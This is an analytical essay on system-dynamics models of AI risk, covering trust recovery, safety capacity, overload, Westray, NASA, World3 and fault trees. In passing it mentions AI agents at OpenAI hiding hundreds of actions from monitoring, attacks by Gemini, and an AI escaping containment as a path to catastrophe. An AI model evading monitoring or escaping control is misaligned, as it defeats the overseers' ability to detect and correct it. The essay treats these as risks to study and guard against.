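The scandal is equally bad in every row, so all of the differences come from the recovery rate, which matters even more if scandals recur. If the recovery rate is 10 per cent and a scandal destroys four-fifths of the remaining trust every ten years, average trust settles at about 0.45, and the gap grows by more than half each decade.

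### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic's asymmetry principle holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he argues that conflicts over risk come less from public ignorance than from social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust. In his data on nuclear power, bad news lowered people's stated trust much more than good news raised it. He reasoned that people need many good experiences to decide somebody is trustworthy, but only a few bad ones to change their minds. Bad events also get more coverage, and people tend to find reports of them more credible.

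Later tests support a weaker version of the asymmetry principle. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Overall, bad events again affected trust more than good ones. But people with firm opinions mostly interpreted events to fit those opinions, and more people opposed the technology than supported it. Together, these two facts could explain much of the asymmetry. Bad events still had more effect than good ones among people without firm opinions.

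White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, reanalysed Slovic's data and ran a new survey. In both, they found less trust asymmetry for news about general policies than for news about specific events. For the pharmaceutical industry the asymmetry reversed, with good policies raising trust more than bad ones lowered it.

*New Information and Social Trust* (2002), based on two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, found evidence that people's reactions to news depended on their initial trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad. In *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, a survey experiment with 393 student nurses, an employer's failure to communicate about risks at work reduced trust more than openness increased it. Further bad news then lowered trust among nurses who already had little.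 If this holds more widely, low trust would make each new scandal more damaging, a reinforcing loop that the equation above leaves out.

These experiments measure how strongly people react to a piece of news, which helps with $f$ but not much with $g$. Repeated surveys are more useful for $g$, but their results disagree. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, tracked British confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies that develop or regulate biotechnology. It fell from 40 per cent in 1996 to 34 per cent in 1999, after a series of food scares. By 2002 it had risen to 50 per cent, even though the government had admitted in 2000 that farmers had unknowingly planted unapproved genetically modified seed on up to 600 farms. James and Marks think knowledge of science may have helped people regain trust. Press coverage had also become more favourable,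 and no harm to health from the technology had come to light.

In January 2013, a Spanish newspaper published secret accounts of the governing party. Trust in politicians immediately dropped by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, but the average effect over about the next three months was only a third of a point and no longer statistically significant. Local scandals in Spain seem to have had longer effects. Solé Ollé and Sorribas found in *Trust no more?* that people gradually stopped seeing their local politicians as more corrupt, but the loss of trust lasted longer. They attribute this to other damage from the scandals, such as fragmented governments and strained budgets. Trust may therefore recover slowly because other stocks have also run down.

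Trust was slow to recover in Germany too. A study by the University of Oldenburg and the research institute LIfBi surveyed 7,008 people about their political trust five times between 2017 and 2023. Trust rose in the first year of the pandemic and then fell considerably. Trust in the police and the printed press did not return to its earlier level before the spring of 2023, according to *How the COVID-19 pandemic has affected political trust*.

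A modeller can reasonably assume that a bad event outweighs a good one, at least when the danger is great and the event is specific. The assumption that recovery takes a decade has much less support. Recovery times in these cases range from months to years, which covers most of the table above. A model of AI risk should therefore report results for several recovery rates.

### Trust and trustworthiness

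In the example, more trust is always better because it strengthens the brake. But trust is a belief about an institution, and it can be wrong. James and Marks divide trustworthiness into good motives and competence. An honest regulator without the skill to test an AI system would have good motives but lack competence.

Recovering trust can be dangerous, as it was when Britain faced BSE, or mad cow disease. Vets discovered the disease in British cattle in 1986, and for years the government assured people that eating beef was safe. Sales dropped in 1990, when the disease turned up in cats, but recovered in the early 1990s. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE might have caused a fatal brain disease in ten young people, and beef consumption fell by 40 per cent. For a decade the public had been eating meat that might carry the disease, so a model that treated the recovery in sales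 as a success would have counted a harm as a benefit.

Trust and trustworthiness therefore need separate variables. Suppose $W$ measures how good the institution is, also from 0 to 1. Restraint then equals $T \times W$, since an institution needs both public support and competence to restrain anyone. If everyone trusts a regulator with a $W$ of 0.4, the gap grows at $0.5 - 0.4$, or 10 per cent a year. In a model that included only trust, the gap would shrink at 50 per cent a year. After five years, the gap would be 1.65 times its starting size in the model with both variables and 0.08 times in the model with only trust.

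The effect of trust also depends on whom people trust. Trust in a regulator makes its rules easier to enforce, while trust in AI companies may reduce the demand for rules. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the complexity of risks such as AI may lead laypeople to rely on experts and authorities. If those experts work for AI developers, high trust could delay the response to a real danger. A model with a single "trust in AI" variable would mix these effects.

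Surveys about AI mostly measure levels of trust rather than rates of change. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in August 2024, before the incidents of 2026, about six in ten had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. A single survey can't show how fast trust falls or recovers, or whether it is deserved. Google's four-month silence about the attacks by Gemini is evidence about trustworthiness, regardless of poll results.

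### Safety capacity and the capability trap

Safety capacity is the stock of skilled staff, tested methods and well-maintained tools that an organization can use to prevent accidents. It grows through hiring, training and maintenance, and shrinks when people leave, methods become outdated or maintenance falls behind. Pressure to deliver cuts the inflow first, because maintenance takes time away from work on the product.

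Nelson Repenning of MIT and John Sterman studied improvement programmes at an American car maker and described what they called a capability trap. When output falls short, managers can have staff work harder or improve how they work. Working harder gives quick results, so managers choose it and cut back on improvement. Output rises at first, which seems to show that the staff had been slacking, but capability then erodes and output falls short again.

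An invented example shows the pattern. Let $K$ be capability and $u$ the share of time spent on upkeep and improvement, so that

$$\text{output} = K\,(1-u), \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = u - 0.2\,K.$$

With $u = 0.2$, capability stays at 1 and output at 0.80. The table shows what happens if managers cut or raise upkeep time by half.

| Years after the change | Output if $u$ falls to 0.1 | Output if $u$ rises to 0.3 |
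|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Long run | 0.45 | 1.05 |

Cutting upkeep looks like the better policy for the first 15 months, so a manager whose performance is reviewed after a year would be rewarded for it.

If the organization has to deliver 0.80 whatever its capability, the model has a tipping point. Upkeep gets only the time left over, $u = 1 - 0.8/K$. At a capability of 1, this is just enough to keep capability steady. If a few people leave and capability drops by 5 per cent, the rest need more time for the same output, upkeep gets less, and capability falls further. After about two years, no time is left for upkeep. A 5 per cent gain would have started the same loop in the other direction. *Why Good Projects Go Bad* (Taylor, Ford and Johnson, 2005) describes similar behaviour in single development projects, which can tip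 into a state where correcting earlier work overwhelms progress.

AI developers have fixed release dates and impatient investors, so the structure plausibly applies to them. It is also a reason for caution about sudden staff transfers, such as Anthropic's move of engineers into safety work in late 2026. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff with an average of four years' experience and adds 100 people with none. The headcount doubles, but average experience halves, and the veterans spend some of their time training the newcomers. Unlike a factory, an AI developer can give part of the work to AI agents, so it may be able to rebuild capacity faster.

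### Overload and collapse

Capacity can also fail within hours, before any staff have left. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) examines disasters in which many small, familiar problems arrived at once. Its main case is the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. The Dutch crew faced a diversion, limits on their working hours, a narrow runway, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages. Together, these ordinary problems impaired the crew's ability to think clearly, and the captain began his take-off without clearance.

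The central stock in their model is the number of unresolved interruptions. New interruptions add to it and successful responses reduce it. A larger backlog increases stress, defined as the pace needed to clear the backlog in time divided by the normal pace. A little stress makes people work faster, which reduces the backlog and forms a balancing loop. Beyond a certain point, stress makes people slower and more prone to error, so the backlog grows and stress rises further, and a reinforcing loop replaces the balancing one.

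Rudolph and Repenning tested the model by raising the arrival rate of interruptions for one minute. When the rate doubled, the backlog rose and then returned to normal. When it rose by 120 per cent instead of 100, the system coped for a few minutes. But at about minute seven, long after the extra load had ended, people began to resolve interruptions more slowly than new ones arrived, and performance collapsed.

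A simplified version with invented numbers shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose a security team at an AI company receives $a$ alerts an hour and has a backlog of $B$:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = a - \frac{B\,(40-B)}{20}.$$

The team works fastest when its backlog is 20 alerts, resolving 20 an hour. If 15 alerts arrive each hour, the backlog settles at 10. If a burst pushes it to 29, it is nearly back to 10 six hours later. If a burst pushes it to 31, it keeps growing and reaches 40 within two hours, at which point the team no longer resolves any alerts.

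With 18 alerts an hour the team still copes, with a steady backlog of about 14, but the threshold is now about 26. The burst the team can absorb has shrunk from 20 alerts to fewer than 13. Someone checking only whether the team was keeping up would see little change. Acting late also requires a deeper cut in the inflow. With a backlog of 35, the team resolves fewer than nine alerts an hour, so managers would have to cut the inflow below nine for the team to recover, even though it had been handling 15.

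The model fits sudden emergencies at AI companies better than chronic overwork. Rudolph and Repenning rely on an old and disputed psychological law, the Yerkes–Dodson curve, in which performance first rises and then falls as stress increases. They note that studies of stress over weeks or months often don't show this pattern, and they limit their claims to problems that people must resolve within minutes or hours. An attack by hundreds of AI agents at once would be that kind of problem, while a year of tight deadlines is closer to the capability trap.

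### The Westray mine and NASA

The best-documented case of production pressure in this literature is the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia, where an explosion killed 26 miners on 9 May 1992, about a year after the mine opened. *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster* (Cooke, 2001) describes a model with four parts: production, staff, safety and mine capacity. The buyer had to pay for all the coal Westray could deliver, up to an agreed amount, but owed nothing for coal the mine failed to produce.

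In the model, managers' commitment to safety is a stock. It falls when they are under pressure to produce and rises when there are more incidents than usual. But incidents such as roof falls also destroy production capacity, and the lost production increases the pressure. Managers then pay less attention to safety, which leads to more incidents and creates a reinforcing loop. Experienced miners leave, and the mine replaces them with novices who take more risks. By late 1991 only 15 of the 70 miners were certified to work in a coal mine.

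The outcome depends on whether the alarm an incident causes has a stronger effect than the lost production, and disaster can happen without any single bad decision. Cooke and Rohleder (2005) later summarized the results in *A Conceptual Model of Operational Risk*, writing that the same production system can run safely or head for disaster, depending on the parameters.

A quiet period can be dangerous as well, because managers who see few incidents turn to other priorities. Cooke simulated an extreme case in which the mine opens with one miner and no incidents ever happen. Managers provide hardly any training and eventually need 85 miners to meet demand. With one incident every ten weeks, they train people properly, and 69 miners are enough. The small incidents make the mine more productive because they keep the managers' attention on safety.

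Cooke acknowledges that he lacks data for many of the model's relationships and therefore assumes simple power laws. He also acknowledges that the model leaves out geology, although the coal seam may have been so unstable and full of methane that no amount of commitment to safety would have prevented the explosion. The model therefore shows how production pressure could have caused the disaster but does not prove that it did.

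After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, Nancy Leveson's group at MIT modelled safety management at NASA. The accident investigators had called for an independent technical authority, a body that would control safety requirements without depending on the shuttle programme for money or approval. In the simulations, this authority could keep risk low for a long time, but it could also fail soon after its creation, and risk then rose. The outcome depended largely on its early credibility. An authority that people respect attracts good engineers and gains influence, which makes it more effective, while one that people ignore loses engineers and influence. Even a successful authority faced complacency, because a long run without accidents made its work seem less necessary.

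Independent evaluators inside AI companies are the closest counterpart. If NASA's case is a guide, they will need power and good staff from the start, since it may be hard to add either once people have learned to ignore the evaluators. The loop through incidents may be weaker in AI than in a mine. A collapsed roof is obvious, but AI agents inside OpenAI could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. If incidents go undetected, the system looks safe to managers, and their commitment to safety declines as it does in a mine without accidents. Reporting near misses would help keep this balancing loop working.

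These models are part of a larger literature that applies system dynamics to safety. *The Application of System Dynamics Modelling to System Safety Improvement*, by Shire, Jun and Robinson, reviews forty such studies. Few of the studies' parameters are likely to transfer to AI, but modellers can reuse the model structures and then measure, for example, how staff turnover and time for upkeep change before a release.

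### Many small harms

Trust and safety capacity might erode across a whole society as well as inside one organization. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive version, a superintelligent system causes it abruptly, for example by seizing resources for its own goal. In the accumulative version, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse.

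Her scenario is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are open to hackers, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation have left them unwilling to believe the authorities trying to restore order. Countries are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

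The accumulative hypothesis overlaps with structural risk, a term that Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe brought into the debate about AI in 2019. Structural risk refers to harm from how a technology changes people's incentives and relations, such as an arms race that nobody wants, rather than from one malicious user or one faulty system. The term describes where the danger comes from, while the accumulative hypothesis describes how it develops over time, so a structural risk could also end in a sudden catastrophe.

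The obvious objection is that societies recover and adapt. A small model helps to show when this is enough. Let $R$ be resilience, from 0 to 1, and let AI-related harms reduce it by $d$ a year. If people repair a fifth of the damage each year whatever the state of society, then

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = 0.2\,(1-R) - d,$$

and resilience settles at $1 - 5d$. Harms keep coming, but the damage stops accumulating, and resilience always returns to the same level after a shock. If repair itself depends on resilience, because it takes working institutions and mutual trust, the equation becomes

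$$\frac{dR}{dt} = 0.2\,R\,(1-R) - d.$$

This version has a tipping point. Once a shock pushes resilience below a certain level, repair can no longer keep up with the damage.

| Damage per year | Resilience if repair is independent | Resilience if repair depends on it | Sudden loss that causes collapse in the dependent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
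| 0.048 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.06 | 0.70 | Falls to zero | None needed |

The two versions are almost the same when there is little damage. Between the first and third rows, resilience in the dependent case falls by only about a third, but the size of shock needed for collapse falls by almost three-quarters. If shocks came once a decade on average, with sizes spread evenly between 0 and 1, the hazard rate would rise from about 2 to 8 per cent a year. A model with a fixed hazard rate would therefore understate cumulative risk.

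So the accumulative hypothesis holds only if harms outpace repair or impair it. Kasirzadeh assumes the latter when she writes that the capacity for self-correction diminishes as impacts accumulate. Loss of trust is the most plausible mechanism, since people who distrust the authorities are less likely to follow instructions in an emergency. But the evidence on trust is mixed. British confidence in biotechnology recovered after the food scares to a higher level than before. In Switzerland, an unusually large share of people became less trusting of others in the spring of 2020, but most of them soon regained their trust.

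Kasirzadeh expects fragility to increase over the long run, even with partial recoveries. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a single setback or recovery is only weak evidence for or against it. But the hypothesis implies that recoveries should tend to become weaker or slower, which repeated surveys could check. Slower recovery is also a warning sign in the equation, where resilience takes about four times as long to return to its usual level after a small disturbance in the third row of the table as in the first.

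Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. She argues that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt the rest. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. The model has the same weakness. In it, resilience falls to zero and stays there, whereas people have rebuilt after every collapse so far, and connections also bring help from places that are less badly hit. It seems easier to defend the claim that accumulated harms could cause a severe global breakdown than the claim that humanity could never recover from one. Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker reading of the hypothesis, in which the outcome is catastrophic rather than existential.

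Kasirzadeh recommends central, international oversight of the most advanced systems to guard against decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across many banks.

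## How far these models can be trusted

A model of a weakened society can predict recovery or collapse depending on a single assumption, such as whether damage also slows repair. System dynamics has standard tests for finding such assumptions, and Forrester and his student Peter Senge wrote an early guide to them. Brian Hayes reports in American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) that the pair's ultimate aim was to make other people confident enough in a model to base policy on it.

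### The standard tests

The simplest test is whether the units match. It would catch the mistake of adding AI releases per year to AI systems in use. The AI Safety Camp team put every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, which weakens this test. Capability and public grievance then have no units, so the test would not detect a modeller adding one to the other.

An extreme-conditions test sets an input to zero or to a huge value and checks whether the result still makes sense. If no chips work, AI research should stop, so a model in which automated researchers carry on without chips fails. The test can also expose a bad choice between adding and multiplying. Suppose a developer relies on both monitoring and access controls. Setting either one to zero removes all protection if the model multiplies their strengths, but leaves the protection from the other if the model adds them.

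A modeller can find out which loop produces a result by cutting one link at a time and rerunning the model. In the two-stock example, efficiency stops accelerating when the number of chips is held constant, so the acceleration depends on the loops that pass through chips.

Sensitivity tests vary a model's numbers within a plausible range. In the capacity-limiter model, capacity levels off at 11 times its starting value if the response is 10 per cent stronger than the growth rate, but grows exponentially if the response is 10 per cent weaker. An estimate with an error of 20 per cent is therefore too imprecise to show even whether capacity will level off.

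A modeller should also try replacing whole equations with plausible alternatives. Only one of the two versions of the resilience model has a tipping point, and no change to the numbers in the other would produce one.

The last test compares the model with data that the modeller didn't use to fit it. A model fitted only to the growth in quarterly additions of AI computing power in 2023 would have predicted 36-fold growth over the next two years. The actual growth was about sixfold, according to Epoch AI's figures.

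### World3 as a test case

World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, has been scrutinized for more than fifty years. It simulates the years 1900 to 2100 with stocks of people, farmland, industrial capital, non-renewable resources and pollution. A larger population has more children, and more capital allows more investment, so population and industry grow exponentially until they reach a limit. In the standard run, resources run out by the middle of the twenty-first century, and industry, food production and population then fall steeply. With twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead.

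Hayes translated the World3 program line by line. Of its roughly 150 equations, 12 describe stocks and 21 describe flows. The rest connect them and involve most of the difficult choices. For example, World3 multiplies the effects of health services, nutrition, pollution and crowding on life expectancy, so a total loss of health services would reduce life expectancy to zero if another rule didn't keep it between 20 and 80 years. The program also needs more than 400 constants and starting values. EncycloReader quotes one of World3's makers, who had fairly high confidence in the loops but admitted that some of the numbers were "pure guesses".

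The economist William Nordhaus criticised this approach twice. MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020) quotes his 1973 review of a world model by Forrester. By Nordhaus's account, the model predicted that material living standards would peak in 1990, but they have risen since then. In *Lethal Model 2* (1992), Nordhaus objected that the original team behind World3, a later model, had not tried to estimate the behavioural equations statistically, and that both World3 and its updated version ruled out continuing technological progress.

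To show how much technological progress matters, he reduced the argument to a small growth model. With his values for the contributions of land, resources and capital to production, output per person grows at the rate

$$g = \frac{h - 0.2\,n - 0.1\,\mu}{0.8},$$

where $h$ is the rate of technological progress, $n$ is population growth and $\mu$ (mu) is the share of remaining resources that people use up each year. He set $n$ at 1 per cent and $\mu$ at 0.5 per cent. Without technological progress, output per person shrinks by 0.31 per cent a year and is 27 per cent lower after a century. Progress of 0.25 per cent a year is enough to stop the decline. At 1 per cent, the low end of the historical range for developed countries, output per person grows about 2.5-fold in a century.

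The World3 team ran sensitivity tests, such as doubling the resources or the farm yields, and usually still found a collapse. Nordhaus thought these tests were irrelevant because a one-off doubling does not represent steady progress. His own result also depends on his model's structure, since he assumed that labour and capital can replace scarce resources. He conceded that decline would be unavoidable if an essential input had no substitute and technology stood still, and concluded that only evidence could settle the dispute.

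In *Update to Limits to Growth*, Herrington (2021) replies that the books did include scenarios with very optimistic technology. In one scenario from the 2004 edition, technology improves by 4 per cent a year, and its rising cost still causes declines, but they are moderate. The scenario with the same resources and ordinary technology ends in collapse. This supports Nordhaus's point that the outcome depends largely on the assumption about technology.

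Herrington also compared four scenarios from the 2004 version with data on ten variables, and counted how often each scenario was the closest match.

| Scenario | Outcome in World3 | Variables for which it was closest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
| Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Very rapid technological progress | Declines without collapse | 7 |
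| New technology and changed social priorities | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

Ties count more than once, and two variables did not match any scenario well enough. Most of the modelled levels were within 20 per cent of the data, which is impressive for a model last calibrated to figures from around 1990. The rates of change fitted much worse. In all four scenarios, food per person was within 15 per cent of the measured level, but over the latest five years it moved in the opposite direction from the data. The poor fit of the rates matters because the book's main claim is about when growth turns into decline.

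The comparison can't show which future to expect, because the two best-fitting scenarios, one with a collapse and one without, hardly differ before 2020. Herrington acknowledges this and leaves open whether a collapse will follow, but still expects growth to stop within about a decade. The match up to 2020 is weak evidence for that, because the scenario that avoids decline fits the levels almost as well.

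In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a computer to adjust 35 of World3's parameters to fit eight data series. The total error fell by 18 per cent, although food, resources and human welfare fitted worse than in the standard run. The recalibrated model still collapses, a few years later and from higher peaks. But the researchers kept the equations, so this result does not address Nordhaus's objection to the model's structure. They also used all the data for fitting, which left none for an independent test. More data would not solve every problem. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) point out in *Understanding Global Systems Today* that some of World3's central quantities, such as total resources and persistent pollution, are hard to measure at all.

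Climate models also consist of stocks, flows and feedback loops, and governments take them far more seriously than World3. Hayes attributes this to decades of careful measurement, hundreds of scientists checking one another's work, and well-understood physics. About a dozen people built World3 in a year or two. Models of AI risk are closer to World3 in all three respects. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025) adds AI data centres to World3 and treats the fact that the model's behaviour changes as expected as a sign that it is suitable. But a model may behave as its builders expect only because it contains their assumptions.

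### Vague concepts and precise numbers

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that numbers make poorly understood concepts look settled. This is called the reification objection, because reification means treating an abstract idea as a real thing. The AI Safety Camp model's score for public grievance, for example, looks like a measurement but isn't one. *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975) examined the role of numbers in the early world models and concluded that Forrester and Dennis Meadows, who led the World3 team, generally overstated their case.

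The AI Safety Camp team answers that a claim can be specific without being confident. When they had to turn their ideas into equations, they found assumptions they had never examined, and their list of open questions grew. They see the causal diagram as their main product and use the simulated curves mostly to check that the diagram is consistent.

This is a good defence of building models, but readers who see only the finished curves can still be misled. World3's makers also insisted that their graphs showed general tendencies rather than predictions. Yet their book makes blunt statements about the future, and in the 1970s Forrester advised a congressional committee to slow population growth by curtailing investment in industry and food production. A curve drawn as a wide band, with the guesses clearly labelled, would be harder to misuse.

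### Subtracting control from capability

The capacity-limiter model subtracts society's restraint from AI's capacity and treats the difference as the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the same kind of difference, which they call the capability–control gap, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how safeguards could fail. They warn that the gap is only shorthand, because neither capability nor control has an agreed scale. Converting both to a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable.

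In an invented example, experts score capability and control in two successive years. Squaring every score keeps the years ranked in the same order and all values between 0 and 1.

| Scores | Capability | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first year | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Original, second year | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Squared, first year | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Squared, second year | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

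The gap shrinks on one scale and grows on the other. If the scores mean only "higher" or "lower", neither scale is more correct, so the question of whether control is catching up has no answer.

Capability and safeguards can be compared directly when both are measured in the same real unit. If AI agents trigger 18 security alerts an hour and a team can resolve 20, the spare capacity is two alerts an hour. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend measuring capability by the demands it places on particular safeguards, and usually keeping the results separate, because in a combined score, improvements in some safeguards could hide a fatal weakness in another. Even a well-measured gap is not a probability of catastrophe, since a growing gap may leave enough margin and a constant one may already be unsafe.

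Delays are easier to compare because they are all measured in time. If companies make important changes to their AI systems every four months and regulators need a year to respond, the regulators are slower whatever units the model uses. That alone doesn't prove danger, because existing rules may already cover the changes, or companies may wait before deploying them. But the shared unit makes conclusions about shortening delays more trustworthy than an exact threshold for the strength of the response.

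### Rare events and similar curves

Smooth equations can also miss the effect of rare events. Suppose serious AI incidents happen once every two years on average, and a government acts only if at least two happen in the same calendar year. A model with a steady rate of 0.5 incidents a year never reaches that threshold. If incidents instead occur at random and independently, the chance of two or more in a given year is

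$$1 - e^{-0.5}(1 + 0.5) \approx 0.09,$$

or 9 per cent, which adds up to a 61 per cent chance that the government acts within ten years. The smooth model would wrongly rule out a response that is more likely than not. A modeller can avoid this by simulating individual incidents thousands of times and reporting the range of results, although this requires assumptions about how incidents cluster.

Different structures can also produce the same early data, as with the growth curves for AI research that nearly coincide at first and later diverge. In Nordhaus's example of population and food, two parameters determine whether the model's output grows exponentially, swings regularly or fluctuates without any pattern, but all three paths begin with exponential growth. More data from that first period would hardly help to tell them apart.

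Experiments can test some of a model's causal links one at a time. For example, a company could randomly assign research tasks to staff with and without AI assistance to measure how much AI speeds up research, whatever the overall trend. Political links, such as a country's response to a disaster, are harder to test this way because researchers can't randomly assign disasters to countries.

### Comparison with fault trees

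Engineers often analyse risk without modelling feedback loops. For example, a fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. At an AND gate, all the events below must happen, and at an OR gate one is enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people.

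In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions:

- such a superintelligence is possible
- somebody builds an AI that can improve itself
- containment fails
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself
- nothing deters it from causing harm

The tree lets anyone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely point to the condition they doubt, which is much harder in a model with one general hazard rate. It also shows where a single measure could block every path to catastrophe.

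Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, and they mark two places where they don't know whether the gate should be AND or OR. One concerns four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in beforehand. Suppose each has an independent 20 per cent chance of failing. The overall chance of failure is 0.16 per cent if any one measure is enough for safety, but 59 per cent if all four are needed. Stating this uncertainty openly is another strength of the method, and these cases also show that uncertainty about structure isn't limited to system dynamics.

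The tree represents time only through categories, such as failures before and during the AI's rapid improvement. The paper notes that building such an AI earlier might make its improvement slower and easier to contain, but would also leave less time to make it safe. The tree can't be used to calculate which effect is larger, because it has no rates or delays. It includes review boards as a way to reduce risk, but has no path from an accident back to stricter boards.

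A modeller can combine a fault tree with a stock-and-flow model. Suppose the fault tree shows that a catastrophe requires an AI to escape and a security team to miss the escape. If escapes occur at a rate of 0.1 a year and the team has a 10 per cent chance of missing each one, the hazard rate is 1 per cent a year. The stock-and-flow model tracks how the backlog of unresolved alerts changes over time. If a growing backlog raises the chance of a miss to 30 per cent, the hazard rate rises to 3 per cent a year.

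### Measured and guessed quantities

A model is easier to judge if readers can tell which of its parameters are measured and which are guessed. *A Global Systems Perspective on Food Demand, Deforestation and Agricultural Sustainability* (2025) sorts its parameters into four groups: those measured directly from data, those estimated from published research, those calibrated so that the model reproduces history, and those set by hand. In models of AI risk, few parameters could be measured directly from data.

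| Quantity | Basis in late 2026 | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Installed computing power | Estimates from company reports, uncertain by about a factor of two | Retirements and chips not yet running |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year | Tests of the same methods at several sizes of training run |
| Effect of AI on research productivity | Mostly staff surveys, with answers from 1.4 to 4 times | Controlled trials with current models |
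| Generation time | Little public data | Length of training runs and time until first use in research |
| Incidents per system-year | Unknown, because nobody counts the system-years | Hours of operation, incidents and near misses |
| Strength of the political response | Guesses | Records of what governments did after each incident |
| Recovery of trust | Surveys from other fields, from months to years | Repeated surveys about AI companies and regulators |
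| Effect of speed on the hazard rate | Guesses | Incident rates at different speeds of release |

Tadepalli's results suggest that better data on the growth of algorithmic efficiency would help most in modeling the research loop. The hazard rate would be easier to estimate if companies published how many hours their systems operate, along with incidents and near misses; this would be the most useful step. Companies already hold much of this information, and publishing it would allow researchers to calculate a rate from what is now only a list of events.

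Near misses are useful data because they are more common than disasters. If incidents are independent, a rate calculated from 10 of them has a standard error of about 32 per cent, and one calculated from 100 has a standard error of 10 per cent. Estimating the risk of catastrophe from the rate of incidents would still be uncertain, because an AI that often makes small mistakes may be less dangerous than one that rarely makes mistakes but can hide them.

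### Models built by AI

AI systems can already do part of the modelling. In *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on turning written descriptions into causal diagrams and on following a user's instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview had the best overall score, 92.9 per cent, and the company's o1 model made no mistakes on the first task. GPT-4o found every link but had trouble labelling links as positive or negative when quantities fell. For example, "Less revenue leads to fewer chips" describes a positive link because both quantities move in the same direction.

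Newer systems would probably score higher. But the tests covered only diagrams, so they don't show how well AI can choose equations, estimate parameters or run the checks that a simulation needs. Schoenberg and colleagues worry that easier tools will lead to more poor models. An AI can also accurately turn a false causal claim into a diagram that looks as convincing as one based on a true claim.
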